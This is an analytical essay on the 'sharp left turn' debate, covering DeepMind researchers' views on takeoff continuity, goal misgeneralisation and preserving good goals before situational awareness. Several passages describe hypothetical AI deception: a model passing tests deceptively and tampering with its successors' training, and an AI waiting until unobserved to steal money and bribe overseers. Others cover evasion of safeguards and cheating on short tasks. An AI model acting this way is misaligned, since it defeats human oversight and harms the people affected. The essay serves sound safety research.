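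Once an AI can do all of it in any field, Byrnes expects it to go far beyond existing human knowledge. He also denies that the human jump was a one-off, since science keeps giving people new abilities. But he would bet on a transition "more gradual than literally a single run" of training, lasting perhaps a couple of years. He fears that people will waste those years.

Pope seems right that the size of the human jump depended on an enormous loss of learning when animals die, which AI training doesn't share. Byrnes still expects acceleration, for reasons based on how learning works rather than on human evolution. Both arguments bear on whether AI models have lasting memory. A model that starts every task afresh loses what it learned in the last one, somewhat as animals lose their learning at death, and a good lasting memory would stop that loss. How much this would help depends on how much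 models learn while people are using them, which can't be worked out from Pope's figures for brains.

Byrnes also wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. By late 2026 AI had proved several famous ones. This is a large and quick advance in one of his three ingredients, the production of new ideas. But software can check a mathematical proof with certainty, and economics and military strategy have no equivalent, so these proofs are weaker evidence about the broad judgment he had in mind.

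### Smooth in what?

The 2025 DeepMind paper, which Krakovna and Varma co-wrote, sets out Google DeepMind's approach, unlike the 2022 posts. One of its working assumptions, which Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity", is that AI's general abilities will not make large, discontinuous jumps as long as computing power, data and research effort increase gradually. The paper explicitly does not assume the same about progress over calendar time.

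The difference matters because AI can supply the research effort itself. The paper uses a simple model in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *c* is a fixed stock of computing power and *θ* is a constant:

d*A*/d*t* = *θc*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

Here *λ* measures how much progress extra research effort brings, and *β* measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. If *λ* is greater than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. For computer chess, the paper cites an estimate of 0.83 for *λ*/*β*, which would mean progress slows down. The median estimates for several other fields are above 1, but they are too uncertain to show whether progress would speed up. Software could therefore improve explosively over time while still improving smoothly relative to research effort.

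For evidence of continuity, the paper cites a study that predicted average scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. An error that large could still hide a dangerous ability. On individual tasks, the authors found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90% in one step, and the two they describe each involved an increase in computing power of about ten times or more. They can tolerate surprises that are not too large, frequent or general. They also worry that someone outside the company could find a way to make models already in public use much more capable before anyone has tested for the new abilities. This is a practical version of the capability overhang in the 2022 post.

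Shah took the same view, speaking for himself, in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026. He thought it "pretty unlikely" that a new model would be unexpectedly capable, so he was content to rely on tests of an earlier model if they left a margin of safety. If AI sped up its own development, he expected progress to be very fast in calendar time but still fairly smooth relative to computing power and labour. He was less confident about a model's behaviour, because small changes late in training could make one model much more inclined to do harm than the last. Developers who rely on a model being well behaved therefore have to test each one before release.

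In April 2026 a LessWrong contributor went through Yudkowsky's 2022 list point by point and concluded that events since then had fit Christiano's views better. There had been no sharp gain, although AI companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. Developers hadn't needed GPT-3's alignment methods to work on GPT-5.4, only methods that could handle the much smaller step from about GPT-5.2. This is decent evidence for disagreement 9, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research. One commenter argued that no jump should be expected while humans still have to guide the work. AI's share of research at the leading companies has kept growing since then. Outsiders can see how quickly results arrive, but they can't easily check the DeepMind assumption, because companies often don't disclose how much computing power they used for a model.

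Christiano may have become less confident of a slow takeoff. Another commenter, who had spoken to him a few days earlier, reported that he now gave it only a 40% chance by his 2018 definition, down from roughly two in three. If the report is accurate, it weakens any claim that events have simply proved him right. It doesn't contradict the DeepMind paper, because the paper's assumption, unlike Christiano's definition, doesn't measure growth in years.

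Even if AI abilities improve steadily, the danger may not rise steadily. A third commenter imagined a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and apparently harmless, until one is just capable enough to pass its tests by deception and tamper with the training of its successors. Shah accepts part of this, and told 80,000 Hours that safety methods have to cope with a system that waits for its chance, which is also a problem for Christiano's breeding programme. Whether such a system would use its new power depends on its goals.

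## What do the DeepMind researchers infer from humans about an AI's goals?

The DeepMind researchers largely accept the goal claim, which is that training an AI for one thing does not by itself make it want that thing. They disagree among themselves about the jump and lag claims. They find some encouragement in human history, because people seem to have kept many of their values when language and writing made them far more capable.

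### A survey of eight people

In the survey that Krakovna published in August 2022, eight members of the team rated their agreement with the 43 points of Yudkowsky's list and added comments. The ratings and comments are anonymous, and the tables sort each row from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't tell whether the people who accept inner misalignment also doubt a sudden jump. Krakovna later commented that the alignment and scalable alignment teams had about 20 to 25 full-time staff, so the eight were roughly a third of them.

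A more serious caveat, which Krakovna raises herself, is that respondents often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much it adds to the risk. Many of them chose "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree" as a result, and she wrote that two separate scores would have been better. Someone who accepts inner misalignment in this survey may therefore still think that developers can deal with it.

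Point 16 on the list, about inner misalignment, was among the points the DeepMind researchers agreed with most strongly. The points they disagreed about most among themselves included 15, on fast and correlated gains in ability, and 21, on abilities generalising further than alignment.

The only comment on point 16 came from someone who rated it "unclear". This person strongly agreed that good training doesn't automatically produce good goals, but found Yudkowsky's wording "more false than not", because training on most measures of error does move a system's goals towards that measure. The human case fits this comment well, since human desires don't match what natural selection favoured but are much closer to it than randomly chosen desires would be.

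Point 15 is that fast gains are likely and that they would simultaneously break many of the conditions alignment relies on. One respondent rejected the first claim and accepted the second. Another mostly agreed but added that fast gains need not be discontinuous, which is close to Christiano's position.

Only two people commented on point 21, and both agreed with Yudkowsky, so the people who disagreed left no reasons. But one of the two saw some hope in humans' ability to extend their values to new situations, since an AGI might manage it too. Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from humans. Part 2 of the sharp left turn posts develops the commenter's idea.

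When Krakovna later reviewed the survey, she thought the team's answers were probably still similar or had moved somewhat towards disagreement. She had not repeated the survey.

### The team's evidence from AI systems

In response to Yudkowsky's claim that many problems appear only above some level of intelligence, one respondent suggested looking for examples in weaker systems. Two months after the survey, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described several. Its seven authors included all five people who wrote the two sharp left turn posts.

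In goal misgeneralisation, a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend, even though all its training feedback was correct. Having a goal here means only that the model acts as though it were pursuing one, so the researchers don't have to settle what an AI really wants.

A toy example in the paper shows how an assistant can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. The assistant learns to book flights for a user called Alice by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that predict her past choices. Alice dislikes all three, so her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. She once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight costing 4. Her true weights score these flights −10 and −12. The weights 1, −5 and 2 score them 9 and 1, so they predict this choice too, as well as the rest of her recorded choices.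 But an assistant that learned those weights would look for expensive night flights.

The researchers found a real case in an existing agent, which developers had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The order changed each time, and during training a partner bot that knew the order often led the way. Shah and colleagues then replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still navigated skilfully, but it followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the mistake. In training, following the partner had almost always meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

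More varied training can help. When the researchers repeated the CoinRun experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was. But developers have to guess in advance which features to vary. The paper also can't show how common goal misgeneralisation is, because the researchers designed many of the examples to produce it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats goal misgeneralisation and badly chosen rewards as the two general ways that training on rewards could produce a misaligned AI.

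### Good goals before situational awareness

In part 2 of "Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model", Krakovna and her co-authors suppose that a left turn will happen and look for the most promising way to handle it. Their plan is to find a goal-aligned model beforehand, meaning one that has beneficial goals and can reason about them, and to rely on it to preserve its goals during the turn. The plan could then succeed even if developers' own methods stopped working.

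The DeepMind researchers expect such a model to want to keep its goals, because a later version of it with different goals would act against what it wants now. They also expect it would avoid a new way of thinking if it could foresee that this would change its goals for the worse.

To protect its goals in this way, a model needs situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and how people train and use it. This helps only if the model has good goals before it gains that awareness. If its goals are still bad, it has a reason to protect them by behaving well until nobody can correct it.

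Shah and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a story in which a company trains an AI to write software that people will approve by clicking "merge". The AI's actual goal is to get clicks, and for a long time the best way to get them is to write useful software. Then it learns from the internet that it is a neural network and that its overseers would shut it down for doing anything catastrophic. It waits until it can act unnoticed, then steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. The researchers considered the story's details implausible, but they knew of no technical reason that ruled out such a catastrophe.

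Under the plan, developers restart the search if they find bad goals, early signs of deception, or awareness without any goals. They also restart it if a jump is approaching and the model is not yet goal-aligned. They train the model to be aware only when they find good goals without awareness.

That order may be hard to achieve with language models, which are trained on internet text, including text about AI, before their developers train them to be helpful. Shah told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers used to favour adding alignment research to this early training data, so that models could help with that research. He said they would now rather filter it out, partly because a model could pick up the character of a malicious AI from it, and partly because a misaligned model could evade the planned safeguards more easily if it had learned about them. Filtering gives developers some control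 over what a model learns about its situation, but much less than the plan requires.

One commenter thought an AI couldn't, even in principle, aim at human flourishing before becoming aware, because it would first have to understand what humans and flourishing are. This seems to stretch the meaning of "aware". A model could know a great deal about people without knowing that it is in training, and only the latter gives it a reason to deceive. But the commenter also suggested asking instead whether a model's goals stay safe as it becomes aware, which is a good question because awareness may well come gradually.

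Krakovna and her co-authors list many ways the plan could fail. Training may favour deceptive models, which may also far outnumber goal-aligned ones. Tools for looking inside a model might find simple facts but miss complex goals. Developers who start again whenever a jump seems near might throw away a good model.

Even a goal-aligned model could fail to notice small changes in its goals or to foresee where a change in its thinking would lead. It might also be unable to reflect on its goals until the jump, when its other abilities arrive. The DeepMind researchers think some reflection will probably come earlier, because many people who are not especially good at planning can predict that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers.

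### Did human values survive?

The DeepMind researchers think a model could keep its goals through a jump in capability, and they cite as evidence that human values seem to have survived the arrival of language and writing. *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, an earlier post they link to, makes the case more confidently. It grants that genetic fitness did not survive humanity's left turn, but argues that human values did, and that people now try to protect those values from the future.

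In Soares's version of the analogy, natural selection stands for the developers, and humans end up without the goal it selected for. In the DeepMind researchers' version, early humans stand for a model that is about to become much more capable, and they keep the goals they already had. Both versions can be right about the same history, and if they are, a model will tend to keep whatever goals it has when its capabilities start to jump, including bad ones.

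Krakovna and her co-authors are cautious about this evidence. Values such as relationships and social status may have lasted because natural selection kept favouring them, rather than because people deliberately preserved them. If so, the human example supports continuing to train the model, which a left turn might leave no time to do. Selection is a better explanation for language than for writing, which is only about 5,000 years old.

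Commenters on the earlier post disputed whether human values had survived. One pointed out that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for fun, and would have run the galaxy in ways that appal people today. On this view, love and laughter look like the core human values only because they lasted. Another replied that most such differences are about how to get what people in every period have wanted, such as safety and happiness. The post's author later held the claim less strongly, but still expected Stone Age and modern people to agree on what would make all humans happy if they had thousands of years to think about it.

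A further comment gives a better reason not to rely on the human case. People can't rewrite their own source code or add grey matter to their brains, but an AI might be able to do the equivalent. Human values may have been stable partly because human brains changed so little.

Krakovna and her co-authors quote Christiano at length. He expects an aligned model to try to think in aligned ways, but sees how it could fail. Humans want to flourish and may still build AI systems that want something else, and an AI could make a similar mistake when it invents a new way of thinking. He suggests treating such an AI as people treat future generations, by leaving it in a good position to solve the problems it will face.

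In Part 2, the DeepMind researchers also use humans to consider how exactly a model would have to preserve its goals. The worst case is an expected utility maximiser, a system that gives every outcome a score and always chooses the action with the highest average score. Only a small set of goals would be safe for such a system to pursue. But humans became more goal-directed as they got better at planning, and they still have many inconsistent preferences. The researchers therefore find it plausible that full consistency is very hard to reach, and that a jump in capabilities would not produce it. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a very capable AI must be a perfect maximiser. It is less reassuring about the harm an imperfect one could do, since inconsistent preferences haven't stopped humans from driving other species to extinction.

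### Keeping a goal that no longer works

The first commenter under part 2 argued that the plan guards against the wrong failure. A model might keep its goals through a left turn and still stop doing what people want, because doing so was never the best way to achieve those goals and only seemed to be while the model was weak.

The *Goal Misgeneralization* paper gives a small example of this. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping better always increased its reward, so training did not favor chopping sustainably over chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. In versions where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it never recovered. Contraception is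 a similar case, because the desire for sex led to reproduction until humans became capable enough to separate the two.

Krakovna replied that she counts generalising a goal correctly as part of preserving it, and agreed that it is a significant challenge for the plan. She expected that a model sufficiently committed to helping people would ask them how its goals should apply when its understanding of the world changed. The authors also conceded, in a second reply on their behalf, that they had ignored the problem by assuming goal-alignment, and that "a lot" depended on the model's goals being beneficial before the jump. The commenter concluded that most of the alignment work must then come well before the left turn, which makes the left turn less important in deciding what to work on.

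The commenter seems right. Krakovna's answer helps if the model's goal is to be helpful, but a model whose only goal is approval would also ask for feedback. The human case doesn't help here, because early humans had nobody to ask how their desires should apply to a world with contraceptives.

### Plausible or extremely likely?

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah, who now leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, said that Yudkowsky's arguments make misaligned goals plausible, but that he doesn't see how they make them "extremely likely". He declined to argue the case in detail because he finds that when he disputes one part of Yudkowsky's worldview, another part turns out to be what was meant. More generally, he knows of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, though he thinks the arguments are good enough to justify working to prevent it.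 In the comment where she gave the team's size, Krakovna had put its estimates of the chance of doom at 10% to 50%, also far from Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

Shah gave a fuller answer to a different argument, that developers will accidentally reward deception. He agrees that this could easily happen, but he expects developers to train models on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, which would naturally produce a model that cheats to get a high score within that time. Taking over the world makes sense only for a model with much longer-term goals. He can't rule out that training on such short tasks will produce those goals, and human history gives some reason to take this seriously, since early humans mostly needed to plan for days or seasons and their descendants make plans that span centuries.

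He takes little comfort from how well current models behave. He has always worried about superhuman models, whose arguments people would struggle to follow and whose reasoning might be too alien to monitor. He thought the models of December 2025, when he recorded the interview, did not yet pose those problems, so success in aligning them was weak evidence about later ones. He also gave little weight to most reports of models scheming, because the models often seemed to him to be playing an evil AI from science fiction or defending a value that was arguably good. He is optimistic more because he expects researchers to meet many of the underlying difficulties early, such as overseeing a model's work, and to have time to make progress on them. Models have become much more capable since he spoke, so their behaviour, good or bad, should now be stronger evidence than he allowed.
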